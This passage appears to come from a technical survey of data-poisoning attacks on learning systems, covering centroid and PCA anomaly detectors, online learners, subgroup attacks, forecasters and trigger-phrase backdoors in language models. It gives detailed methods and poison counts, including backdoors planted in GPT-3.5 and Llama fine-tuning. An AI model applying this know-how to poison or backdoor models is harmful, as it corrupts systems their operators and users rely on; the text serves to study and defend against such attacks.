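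Kloft and Laskov describe this limit as a much stronger guarantee than the exponential number of records needed to attack a full memory, but the limit assumes an attacker who controls only some of the new records, while the exponential result assumes one who controls all of them. The protection comes from the honest records. In a full memory the weight $1/n$ becomes $1/(n+i)$, which shrinks the attacker's push and the honest records' pull equally, so the limit is the same and the detector just takes longer to reach it. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\nu = 20\%$, the displacement reaches 95% of the limit after about 3,700 records in the fixed memory and about 41,000 in the full one.

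The limit applies to the average displacement, and variation around that average shrinks only as $n$ grows. In a memory of ten records, a single attack point moves the centre by 0.1 radii, about twice the limit for a 5% attacker. Like the contamination fraction, $\nu$ is measured only over the records that this centre learns from, so someone who sends 80% of the reports in one customer's job history can move that customer's average by four radii.

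### Rejected honest records and false alarms

The derivation of $\nu/(1-\nu)$ assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, however far the centre has moved. But as the centre moves towards $A$, a real detector would reject honest points on the far side because they fall outside the radius. Those points would have pulled the centre back the most. Rejecting them also raises the attacker's share of the accepted records, so the centre moves faster.

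Kloft and Laskov therefore drop the assumption and add a safeguard. If the detector would reject more than a share $\alpha$ of honest traffic (here a false-alarm rate, not a decay factor), the software returns the centre to its starting position. The expected displacement then stays below

$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

If no false alarms are allowed, the bound equals the earlier limit. If false alarms are capped at 0.5%, the bound rises from 0.053 to 0.058 radii for an attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic, and from 0.250 to 0.256 for one who supplies 20%. The proof also requires honest traffic to be symmetric about the original centre in the direction of attack, so that a reset cannot help the attacker.

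Both versions assume that honest traffic does not drift. If it does, honest records pull the centre towards their new location, and the false-alarm rule may move the centre back to an outdated position. Drift can also hide an attack. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes greenhouses where a detector retrains on rolling windows because plants grow and heating patterns change with the seasons. An attacker could add small, slowly growing anomalies over several weeks until the detector accepts a harmful rise in humidity as normal.

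### Tests on recorded web traffic

To test the theorems, Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 web requests over ten days at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany and drew 2,950 at random as the honest pool. For harmful traffic they used 69 examples of 20 known exploits, code that takes advantage of flaws in server software. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, which gives about 16.8 million possible dimensions, though 250 combinations of them captured 99% of the variation.

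In one experiment the attacker controlled all new traffic, and the detector removed nearest neighbours from a memory of 250 requests. Kloft and Laskov set the radius so that 0.1% of the training requests would cause false alarms. The attacker got each of the 20 exploits accepted by replacing 2% to 35% of the memory, or roughly 5 to 88 requests. The attack progressed linearly, at about half the average-out speed. Kloft and Laskov attribute the slower pace to having to approximate ideal attack points with valid web requests, which they built by joining pieces of real ones.

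A full memory would have offered little protection here. With a training set of 1,000 requests, the exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the accepted region, and at such short distances the logarithmic and linear formulas give nearly the same result.

The restricted attacker faced a harder task. By inverting the limit, Kloft and Laskov calculated that he would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. They then simulated attacks with two of the exploits on an average-out detector:

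| Exploit | Calculated share needed | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the accepted region | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Furthest from it | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The agreement is close, but the simulations drew honest requests at random from a fixed pool, so there was no drift. The tests therefore support the formula where its main assumption holds, but provide little evidence about a site whose traffic changes from week to week. The false-alarm cap is also hard to apply in practice. Kloft and Laskov found 0.5% a workable threshold by measuring false alarms on 500 requests they knew to be honest. An operator has no such labels for live traffic and would have to find out which rejected requests were harmless.

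### Other learners

Kloft and Laskov argue that security needs theorems because an attacker looks for any outcome that is possible, and experiments show only the typical ones. Their bounds cover every attacker who obeys the stated rules, including those using strategies nobody has thought of. The formulas do not predict how fast a real attack would progress, because a real attacker usually knows less than the worst-case attacker and makes mistakes. They are also exact only for a mean with a fixed acceptance radius, and most production predictors are more complicated.

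Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, studied a detector that learns the main patterns of variation in a network's traffic and retrains every week. He increased the volume of poisoned traffic by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. At 5% and 15%, the detector missed far more attacks within a few weeks. The slower increases took many weeks to do the same damage but were harder to notice.

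*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) shows that, for classifiers that learn one record at a time, the speed of an attack depends on which records a filter admits. The paper's fast attack ends with small adjustments made by points of decreasing size. It stays fast if the filter admits those points, but can become very slow if the filter admits only points of a fixed size. Some filters prevent the attacker from reaching the target.

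The limit for an attacker with a small share does not hold in general. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) proves that poisoners can manipulate linear and logistic regressions arbitrarily once the number of parameters reaches $169H^2/P^2$, where $H$ and $P$ are the numbers of honest and poisoned records. That is about 61,000 parameters when 5% of records are poisoned and 2,700 when 20% are. The result holds even when training limits how much any one record can change the model, but it assumes that the honest inputs are random and have no preferred direction. It also covers a single training set rather than a stream, as does the worst-case bound in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026), which applies to small regressions that databases use to locate records. The 2026 paper mentions injection over time as a possible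 extension.

In neural networks, more poison does not always do more harm. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) examines detectors that map each program into a learned space and measure its distance from the centre of harmless programs. Adding more poisoned samples sometimes made the attack less successful, because making room for them in that space could push the malware that the attacker wanted to hide further from the harmless centre.

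## Laboratory attacks on models that update as data arrive

The centroid theorems cover a model that is a single mean. To study larger models, researchers design attacks and test them on stored datasets, feeding the records to a learner one at a time or in small batches. The early experiments concerned network traffic, and most later ones use image classifiers.

### Slow poisoning of a network detector

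*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) attacked the kind of traffic detector that Nelson analysed again a year later. The detector measures the volume of traffic on every link of an internet provider's backbone and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the measurements vary most. On Abilene, the US research backbone that supplied the data, four directions captured most of the variation. The detector treats variation along these directions as normal, subtracts it from each new measurement, and raises an alarm if the remainder is large.

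The attacker wants to flood a victim with traffic later without setting off the alarm, so he first sends varying amounts of junk traffic along the same route. This raises the variance of traffic on that route, which tilts one of PCA's main directions towards the route and makes the later flood look like normal variation. The weakest attacker in the study sends junk at random times. A better-informed attacker can see the current volume on the link where his traffic enters, and adds junk only when that volume is already high.

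In the team's preliminary experiments, a detector trained on clean traffic missed 4% of attacks. Adding 4% more traffic along the poisoned route doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%.

The detector retrains every week after removing any anomalies it found in that week's data, so an attacker can shift it gradually, as with a centroid. In the preliminary experiments, an attacker who increased the traffic volume by 5% each week had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. A companion paper, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, reports that the gradual approach needs much less junk traffic but takes moderately longer.

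Rubinstein and colleagues propose a defence that looks for directions that maximise the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the measurements from their median. Extreme values affect this much less than they affect the variance. The defence also sets the alarm threshold differently, to allow for more frequent large remainders. Under moderate poisoning, the original detector became little better than guessing, while the robust one hardly changed and protected nearly all routes. On clean traffic, the two performed about equally well. However, all the attacks worked by raising variance, which suited them to the original detector. An attacker who knew about the change might do better against the robust one.

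In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) poisoned detectors that keep retraining a neural network to reproduce normal sensor readings from industrial control systems. The attacks succeeded, but the detectors were apparently more robust to poisoning than models in other fields.

### When in the stream an altered record does most harm

If a model learns from records in order, an attacker with a limited budget has to decide which ones to alter. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, showed that the answer depends on when the model's predictions matter. Let $w_t$ be the model after $t$ of $T$ records and $f(w_t)$ its error rate. In the semi-online setting a company trains on the stream and then deploys the result, so the attacker tries to maximise $f(w_T)$. In the fully online setting the model makes predictions throughout, and the attacker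 tries to maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t).$$

The job service is in the fully online setting if it updates after every job.

The experiments used a linear classifier that took one gradient step per record. In four separate tasks, it had to distinguish one synthetic cluster of points from another, handwritten ones from sevens in the MNIST collection, sandals from boots in a similar collection of clothing images, and spam from ordinary email. Each stream had only 400 records. The classifier started from a model trained on a separate clean set, and without an attack it was more than 90% accurate.

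Wang and Chaudhuri assumed an attacker who knew the whole stream in advance, including its order, and could alter a fixed number of records as long as every input stayed between −1 and 1. They tried three ways of choosing which records to alter. The first repeatedly altered whichever record had the most effect, the second altered the most effective block of consecutive records, and the third altered a run of records at the start and then others at regular intervals. Except on the synthetic clusters, these attacks were highly effective, and they beat both simple label flipping and an attack that ignored the order of the stream. The first two generally did best when only the final model counted, and the third generally did best when every model produced along the way counted.

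The table shows where the first two attacks altered records, for three ways of setting the learning rate.

| Learning rate | Only the final model counts | Every model counts |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End of the stream | Start, or sometimes spread out |
| Falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$ | End of the stream | Start, or sometimes spread out |
| Falls as $1/t$ | Start | Start |

A constant learning rate gives recent records more weight, so an attacker who targets only the final model alters the last records. If the attacker targets the model at every step, changing an early record is more effective because it affects all later predictions.

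The bottom row need not contradict the earlier result that long memories resist attack. A learning rate of $1/t$ can produce a plain average with equal weights, but for three of the four datasets the rate was $0.25/t$. In the simplest case, a single number fitted by half the squared error, this rate gives the first of 400 records about 97 times the weight of the last. The model makes its largest steps at the beginning and then learns too slowly to correct them. Wang and Chaudhuri found this schedule the most vulnerable of the three, and they also suggest that the reason is its dependence on a few early records. A falling learning rate alone does not guarantee the protection of a long memory, so an operator who wants that protection has to check the weights a schedule produces.

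They recommend methods in which no single model depends heavily on a few records, such as averaging the models from the second half of the stream, but leave testing this to future work.

### An attacker who cannot see the future

A real attacker rarely knows which records will arrive next, so the attacker in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) knows only the records so far, the current model and the update rule. When a record $z_t$ arrives, this attacker can replace it with an altered record $a_t$ before the learner uses it.

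They treat this as a problem of optimal control, the branch of mathematics that plans a sequence of actions to steer a changing system at the lowest total cost. The system here is the model, with parameters $\theta_t$. At each step the attacker pays

$$g_t = \lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t),$$

where the first term measures how far the model is from what he wants, the second measures how much he altered the record, and $\lambda$ sets their relative importance. He tries to minimise the expected sum of $\gamma^t g_t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 so that later costs count a little less.

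The attacker cannot calculate this expectation without knowing how the data are generated, so he estimates it from past records. He simulates future records by sampling from past ones, plans the best alterations to them, makes only the first, and plans again when the next real record arrives. This method is called model predictive control, and engineers also use it to run chemical plants.

In a synthetic test, honest data pulled two cluster centres towards −1 and +1 while an attacker tried to push them out to −3 and +3. Over 500 records, the attacker's total cost was 3,643 with no attack and 1,256 with full knowledge of the future data. An attacker who planned ahead without that knowledge had a cost of 1,265, achieving 99.6% of the possible reduction. A greedy attacker, who minimised only the current step's cost, achieved about 11% because each alteration was too small to move the model much.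 The planner made large alterations at first and then needed only small ones to keep the centres in place.

The team then ran ten tasks on real datasets, five with a classifier and five with a clustering program, using streams of 300 records. The planner matched the attacker with full knowledge on the seven tasks where it could plan 80 records ahead. On the other three, planning that far would have taken too long, so it planned only 20 ahead and did worse. The time limit was 24 hours per stream, or almost five minutes per record, a pace far too slow for a busy production stream. A second method, which trained an attack policy beforehand on 1,000 records, avoided replanning and came close to the full-knowledge attacker on most tasks.

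Zhang and colleagues also prove that the attacker's loss from not knowing the data's distribution is at most proportional to the error in the attacker's estimate of it. With the $\gamma$ of 0.99 used in the experiments, this bound is looser than the obvious one (the maximum cost at every step) unless the errors in the estimated probabilities add up to less than about 1%. The experiments are therefore better evidence that an attacker loses little by not knowing the future, at least when future data resemble past data. Every stream consisted of random draws from a fixed dataset, and drift would make the attacker's simulated futures less accurate.

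### How far a sustained attack moves a model

If the attack never stops, the model should settle somewhere between the truth and what the attacker wants. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, calculated where. In their setup a "teacher" generates inputs and true outcomes $y$, and a "student" with the same structure learns from them. The attacker wants the student to predict $y^*$ instead, and replaces each outcome with the mixture

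$$y^\dagger = (1-a)\,y + a\,y^* .$$

The record is correct when $a=0$ and shows exactly what the attacker wants when $a=1$. The attacker's loss includes a term proportional to $C a^2$ for the alteration and a term for the gap between the student's predictions and $y^*$. When $C$ is low, alterations add little to the loss, so the attack is strong.

Let $d$ be the student's distance from the teacher as a fraction of the distance between the teacher and the attacker's target. For a linear model that learns from very large batches, the best attack eventually gives

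$$d = a = \frac{1}{1+C}.$$

As the penalty on alterations falls, the student moves smoothly towards the target, but its accuracy can drop suddenly. Suppose outcomes are positive or negative and the attacker wants to reverse them all, so $y^* = -y$. The student then predicts $(1-2d)$ times the true value. While $d$ is below one half, every prediction has the right sign and accuracy is 100%. Once $d$ passes one half, at $C=1$, every sign is wrong and accuracy is zero. In this idealised case, an operator who monitors only accuracy would get no warning, even though the predictions would shrink towards zero before the drop.

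The learning rate does not appear in the formula. To a first approximation, it affects only how quickly the student reaches its final state. An exponentially weighted average works the same way. If every reported duration is 30 minutes too long, the average ends up 30 minutes too high whatever $\alpha$ is, and a smaller $\alpha$ only delays this. Slow updates therefore protect against a brief attack and give the operator time to notice a long one, but they do not reduce the eventual error from an attack that continues.

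Batch size does matter if the attacker has to use the same $a$ for a whole batch. For a greedy attacker and batches of $P$ records, the student's average position settles at

$$d = \left(1 + \frac{P}{P+2}\,C\right)^{-1}.$$

With $C=1$, $d$ is 0.75 when records arrive singly, 0.55 in batches of ten and 0.50 in very large batches. The attacker can fit the alteration $a$ to a single record, but for a large batch he must choose one that works on average. If he can choose a different $a$ for every record, $d$ is 0.75 at any batch size, so larger batches offer little protection.

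An attacker may also reach only a fraction $\rho$ of each batch. In large batches, $d$ then falls to about $1/(1+C/\rho)$, or 0.09 for $C=1$ and a tenth of the records. This formula assumes he can exaggerate outcomes without limit. For large batches $d$ equals $\rho a$, so if a check on the data capped $a$ at 1, an attacker with a tenth of the records could move the model at most a tenth of the way, the same proportional effect as in a plain mean.

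Margiotta and colleagues tested these predictions on two image tasks. A simple classifier and a small neural network learned to separate handwritten ones from sevens. Two larger networks, already trained on other images, updated only their last layer to separate cats from dogs. The accuracy of all four models collapsed once the attack passed a critical strength, though less abruptly than predicted.

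The greedy attacker of Margiotta and colleagues performed almost as well as one with full knowledge of the future, while the greedy attacker of Zhang and colleagues failed. The two methods value progress differently. One gradient step moves the model very little, so an attacker that counts only the immediate benefit gains almost nothing by altering the data. Margiotta and colleagues multiplied the benefit of the next step by a factor that reflects how long the change will last. With that correction, looking only one step ahead was nearly sufficient and required far less computing than planning a long sequence.

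### Updates that prepare a later collapse

An operator has a chance to stop an attack that lowers accuracy gradually. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) looked for an attack that leaves accuracy almost unchanged until a single update causes most of the damage.

The idea follows from what a gradient step does to the loss $L$ on test data. If $g$ is the gradient computed from a new batch and $\beta$ is the learning rate, then

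$$L(\theta - \beta g) \approx L(\theta) - \beta\, \nabla L(\theta)^\top g .$$

In ordinary training, a new batch resembles the test data, so its gradient $g$ points in a similar direction to the test-loss gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$, and the update reduces the loss. Over many updates, the attacker steers the model to a point where its accuracy is still good but the two gradients point in opposite directions for one particular batch. Training on that batch then increases the loss, even if the batch is clean.

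The largest effects come from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices calculate model updates from their own data and send only the updates to a central server. The attacker altered the updates themselves. A neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was still 82.09% accurate after 20,000 clean updates followed by 1,000 altered ones. A single update from a clean batch then cut its accuracy to 27.66%. With the same limit on the size of each update, directly poisoning one batch reduced accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%. On MNIST, the final update after 200 preparatory ones left the model 22.49% accurate.

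Stricter limits on update size helped. Under the strictest limits on CIFAR-10, accuracy after the final update of a prepared attack ranged from about 64% to 83%, depending on the attack's strength and how the limit measured update size. Such limits also slowed ordinary training. On MNIST, the strictest limit left accuracy at 51.28%.

Accuracy falls much less when the attacker can alter only records. In that experiment the attacker changed the training images slightly, and in the main comparison the final update lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most about 12 percentage points, from 81.34% to 69.35%. That run also changed a setting of the training program, which someone who only supplies data could not do. Without that change the largest fall was 11.04 points. When the attacker altered only a tenth of each batch, the fall was 6.23 points. The drop to 27.66% is therefore weak evidence about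 the risk to a service that collects records and calculates its own updates.

The share of poisoned data also depends on how much of the training history is counted. Pang and colleagues note that when every batch is poisoned for two passes through the data, after 40 clean passes, the poisoned batches make up only 4.76% of what the model has learned from. However, they make up 100% of the latest 1,000 updates, which determine the model's state when the final batch arrives.

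Their attack is most dangerous where each update goes live immediately. In the retraining loop described earlier, a test on clean data before release would catch a drop to 27.66%, and the old model would stay in use. But that model would still contain the preparation, so the operator would also need to restore an earlier version. The attack also requires the attacker to know in advance which batch will trigger the collapse.

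### Attacks on the monitor, and the limits of the laboratory

Some operators use a second learned model to detect drift and decide when the first has become unreliable, which gives the attacker another target. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied this case in the malware experiments mentioned earlier. Previous research had shown that poisoning can make a malware classifier fail, but it was unclear what happens when a drift detector runs alongside the classifier, because the two are built differently and for different purposes, and a poisoned record that fools one might not fool the other.

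These experiments generally gave the attacker more knowledge and control than a real one is likely to have. Wang and Chaudhuri assumed an attacker who knew every record in advance. When they mapped which blocks this attacker chose, he altered between 40 and 160 of the 400 records. Zhang and colleagues' planning attacker could alter all 300 records in a stream. Most of the datasets were small public collections without drift, and few of the learners had any defence beyond a limit on input values or update size.

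Experiments under such conditions test whether a capable, informed attacker can damage a model, and he often can. They do not measure how often anyone tries, or how much harm an ordinary fault does. Wang and Chaudhuri's label flipping, in which the attacker did not optimise the content of the records, is the closest these experiments come to a fault. It did less damage than their best attacks, even when they chose the most harmful of three placements for the flipped labels.

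## Experiments on whether more clean data dilutes bad records

When records are simply averaged, adding clean ones dilutes the effect of a fixed number of bad ones. If trained models behaved the same way, an attacker would need ten times as many poisoned records to do the same damage to a dataset ten times as large. Papers on poisoning have usually assumed something like this, since they state the number of records an attacker can poison as a percentage of the training data.

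### A fixed share of poisoned images

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested the assumption on image classifiers. They kept the poisoned share at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000. Two of the four attacks install a backdoor, which makes the classifier misclassify any image that carries a small patch, called the trigger. The other two make it misclassify one specific, unaltered image. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

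| Attack | 5 poisoned of 500 | 50 of 5,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (one image) | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| Convex polytope (one image) | 100% | 88% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 53% |

Neither the share of poisoned records nor their number explains the results for all four attacks, since every row would be flat if only the share mattered and would rise if only the number did. Some of the irregularity probably arises because each attack kept the network and training method of its original paper. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the test with one set-up for all four, success rates never exceeded 33% and still followed no steady trend.

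Two experiments in that common set-up together show dilution. When 250 of 2,500 images were poisoned, the feature collision attack succeeded 93% of the time and the convex polytope attack 49%. When 250 of 25,000 were poisoned, the rates fell to 14% and 2%. The poisoned images in each trial all came from one class. The smaller set had only 250 images per class, so the attacker had altered every image of that class. In the larger set, about nine tenths of the class was clean.

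### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that more clean data barely diluted the effect of poisoned records on language models, which learn to predict how a text continues. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The largest model therefore saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

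The attack was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger, and 400 to 900 random tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents randomly through the training data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The experiments measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output. A rise of 50 is noticeable, and all the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

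These runs alone don't show whether more clean data dilutes the poison, because the models grew along with the data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so they could have learned the trigger more easily and offset some dilution. The team therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still determined the result.

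The fine-tuning experiments, which train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, keep the model fixed and vary the amount of data much more. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, on English questions and answers. In the poisoned examples, a trigger followed the question and the answer was in German. They counted an attack as successful when the trigger switched the language more than 80% of the time. Success required between 50 and 90 poisoned examples whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, so the share needed fell from at least 5% to less than 0.1% as the dataset grew.

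The number of bad records needed was nearly constant, though it did seem to grow slightly with more data. According to a curve the team fitted to these runs, the number rises by about 17% when the data increases a hundredfold. The team warns that other curves fit about as well, and many of the results for the largest dataset come from a single run.

### Why clean data do not dilute a rare trigger

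Clean records can correct a model only about things they contain, and they don't contain the trigger. A simplified calculation shows what follows. Let $d$ measure how far the model's response to the trigger has moved from normal ($d=0$) to what the attacker wants ($d=1$), and suppose each poisoned record closes a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining gap, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If every clean record pulled $d$ back by the same fraction, $d$ would be an exponentially weighted average. It would settle on average at the poisoned share, whatever the learning rate. If clean records leave $d$ alone instead, then after $m$ poisoned records

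$$d = 1-(1-\eta)^m .$$

The number of clean records has dropped out of the formula, and the learning rate now matters.

Souly and colleagues also tested the learning rate, using GPT-3.5-turbo and datasets of 1,000 examples. OpenAI's service lets customers multiply its standard rate. The attack needed 90 poisoned examples with a multiplier of 1 but only 20 with a multiplier of 16. The formula correctly predicts that a higher rate reduces the number needed, but it overstates the effect. For small $\eta$, it predicts that sixteen times the rate would need about a sixteenth of the records. The true reduction was at most about ninefold, even allowing for the team having tested numbers in steps of ten.

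As with recency weighting, an operator who raises the learning rate so that a model follows drift more quickly also reduces the number of poisoned records an attacker needs. The effect of poisoning late in training also depended on the learning rate. When the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, at a constant rate, 100 poisoned examples at the end of training were very effective. Poisoned examples at the end had little effect when the rate fell steadily towards zero, because the model had almost stopped learning by then.

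The Llama experiments enlarged the dataset with only one kind of clean data, ordinary harmless instructions. The attack was meant to make the model refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The team included one refused harmful request for every poisoned example, so half of the harmful requests were poisoned whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Adding harmless instructions barely diluted the attack, but the experiments did not test the effect of adding thousands of extra refusals.

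There is some evidence that clean data work much better when they are relevant to the attack. In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo models had been trained on 90 or 180 poisoned examples to switch to German. Fine-tuning them on about 100 German questions with English answers was enough to bring the attack's success rate below 30%. When Llama was trained on all its poisoned examples first, it took about 100,000 harmless instructions afterwards to bring the success rate close to zero. The comparison is rough because the models and backdoors differ. In both cases the clean data came last, which gave them an advantage they wouldn't have in a shuffled dataset.

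### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

How many poisoned records would defeat even the best possible defence? Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose an answer that depends on how hard the prediction is to learn. Suppose the most efficient learning method needs $n$ clean records to predict a given input correctly with some fixed probability. The conjecture is that with a training set of $N$ records, every method fails once an attacker can make on the order of

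$$\frac{N}{n}$$

insertions and removals. "Fails" means that the method does no better on that input than a random guess, and "on the order of" hides a constant factor. The attacker knows how the clean data arise. The intuition is that if $N/n$ of the records are poisoned, a random sample of $n$ records contains one poisoned record on average, so the learner can't count on a clean sample of the size it needs.

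One of the cases in which Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture is easy to apply to the job service. Suppose the service has 1,000 equally active customers. Each customer's jobs are either always short or always long, and one customer's jobs reveal nothing about another's. To predict the length of a customer's jobs, the service must have seen at least one of them. A random sample of 1,000 records includes a job from a given customer with a probability of 63%, and a sample of 2,300 does with a probability of 90%, so $n$ is on the order of 1,000. With a log of 100,000 records, the lethal dose under the conjecture is around 100 changes.

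A direct count gives the same result. The customer has about 100 records in the log. If the attacker reverses 50 of them, 50 are marked "short" and 50 are marked "long", and the service can only guess. Each reversal counts as a removal plus an insertion, so the 50 reversals make 100 changes.

If the log grows to a million records from the same 1,000 customers, each customer has 1,000 records and the attack takes 1,000 changes. If it grows to a million because the service now has 10,000 customers, each still has 100 records. Both $n$ and $N$ have then risen tenfold, and the attack still takes 100 changes.

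Wang and colleagues prove the same relationship in two other simplified settings, one where the classes are perfectly separated and one where each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points. They also argue more generally that the more alike two possible sources of data are, the more records a learner needs to tell them apart, and the fewer an attacker has to change to make one look like the other. The relationship remains a conjecture for learning problems in general.

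The experiments support the conjecture only indirectly. The defence they used splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote, so one inserted record can change at most one vote. Training the individual models on randomly altered copies of the images made them more data-efficient, and the defence could then provably withstand two to three times as many poisoned records at similar accuracy. But when each model needs less data, the data can be split into more parts, which gives more votes, so this improvement would have happened whether or not the conjecture is true of other defences.

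The conjecture sets a ceiling on how much poisoning the best defence could tolerate. Souly and colleagues tested ordinary training, which can fail far below that ceiling. Their finding that 250 documents sufficed at every size is therefore compatible with the conjecture, even though $N/n$ grows with the dataset.

### Attacks on one subgroup

An attacker can find a place where clean data are scarce without using a trigger. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi et al., 2020) targets natural subgroups of the data, such as people who share certain recorded traits or images that a network represents similarly. In the simplest version, the attacker adds mislabeled examples from the subgroup. The attacker doesn't see the real training data or the model's parameters, but has a separate sample of similar data.

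On CIFAR-10, 126 poisoned images produced an error rate of 74% in one subgroup, while accuracy on all other images stayed about the same. On a dataset of face images, 29 poisoned images raised one subgroup's error by 50%. These are the paper's most striking cases, and the damage varied between subgroups. An operator who monitored only average accuracy would probably have missed both attacks.

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, explain the effect with an idealised model that treats each subgroup separately and gives all its members the subgroup's most common label. An attacker can then change the prediction for every member by flipping just over half of the subgroup's labels. The number of flips needed grows with the subgroup's size and does not depend on records outside it. Gupta and colleagues expected larger networks to behave more like this model because of their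 greater capacity to memorise rare groups. In 1,626 poisoning experiments on images and text, larger models were more vulnerable.

Models that can't treat subgroups separately are harder to attack in this way. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, attacked two kinds of linear classifier that predict whether a person has a high income. They divided the people into 20 clusters and chose three in which the clean model classified every low-income person in the test data correctly. To make the model misclassify nearly all of these people, they had to add between 1,630 and 2,428 poisoned records to 15,682 clean ones. That is two to three times the number of records in an average cluster, even though the attacker knew all the training data and could invent any record.

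For one of the two classifiers, Suya and colleagues also proved that any attack would need at least about 1,670 to 1,860 poisoned records, depending on the cluster, to produce practically the same final model. A different model that also fails on the cluster might require fewer. Partial damage certainly required fewer, since two fifths of the poisoned records had already reduced this classifier's accuracy on the three clusters to between 20% and 52%.

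A linear classifier uses the same weights for every record, so clean records from the other clusters help limit how far bad records can shift the prediction. They can't do this in the idealised model of Gupta and colleagues.

### Counting the records that bear on a prediction

The experiments mostly agree once the count includes only the data that influence the prediction in question. For a predictor that averages past outcomes with non-negative weights, this has an exact form. Let $w_j$ be the weight of record $j$ in one particular prediction. The contamination fraction for that prediction is

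$$\varepsilon_* = \frac{\sum_{j\ \text{bad}} w_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

In a plain mean, all records have equal weight, so $\varepsilon_*$ is the bad share of the whole log, and adding any clean record lowers it. If the job service averages each customer's jobs separately, clean jobs from other customers have no weight in a given customer's average and leave $\varepsilon_*$ unchanged. The extreme case is a trigger phrase, where, by analogy, the poisoned examples have almost all the weight in the model's response to the phrase, so $\varepsilon_*$ is close to 100% however small their share of the dataset.

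The same reasoning explains why the image attacks weakened when the training set grew tenfold while the number of poisoned images stayed at 250. The added images came from the same ten classes, including the class the attacker had poisoned and the target image's own class, so they did affect the prediction.

For most trained models, though, nobody can tell beforehand how much weight each record will carry, and an operator can't judge how well clean data protect a segment just by counting the segment's records. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Rose and colleagues tested linear classifiers on the same income data and found no correlation between the size of a subgroup and how easily an attack on it succeeded. That is plausible for a model in which records from outside the subgroup also carry weight.

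## Experiments on forecasters, database predictors and models that read live tables

When researchers can't calculate in advance how much a record will influence a predictor, they can add bad records to its data and measure what changes. Several groups have done this with the kinds of predictors that companies use in their operations, including price and traffic forecasters.

### Forecasts built from the latest values

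Time-series forecasting predicts a quantity from its own past, such as tomorrow's number of jobs from the numbers on the last few days. A standard choice is the autoregressive model, which takes a weighted sum of the last $d$ values:

$$\hat{x}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \theta_i\, x_{t-i}.$$

To predict further ahead, the model uses its own forecasts in place of values that have not arrived yet. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) gives an example with $d=2$, a weight of 0.5 on the latest value and a weight of −0.6 on the one before. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecasts are 0.4 for Wednesday, −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday.

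If someone raises Tuesday's value by 1, Wednesday's forecast rises by 0.5, Thursday's falls by 0.35 and Friday's falls by 0.475. Each shift is still a weight times an error, but the weight now depends on the day and can be negative.

Alfeld and colleagues studied an attack on a fixed linear model that forecasts from the last $d$ values of a series. The attacker alters only those values, within a budget, to bring the forecasts as close as possible to a chosen series. Because the model is linear, standard optimisation software can find the best alteration. The attacker has to know the model's weights, but can work them out from a few successive forecasts and a little other information. The paper calls this poisoning, but the model never changes, so the effect on new forecasts ends once $d$ correct values have replaced the altered ones.

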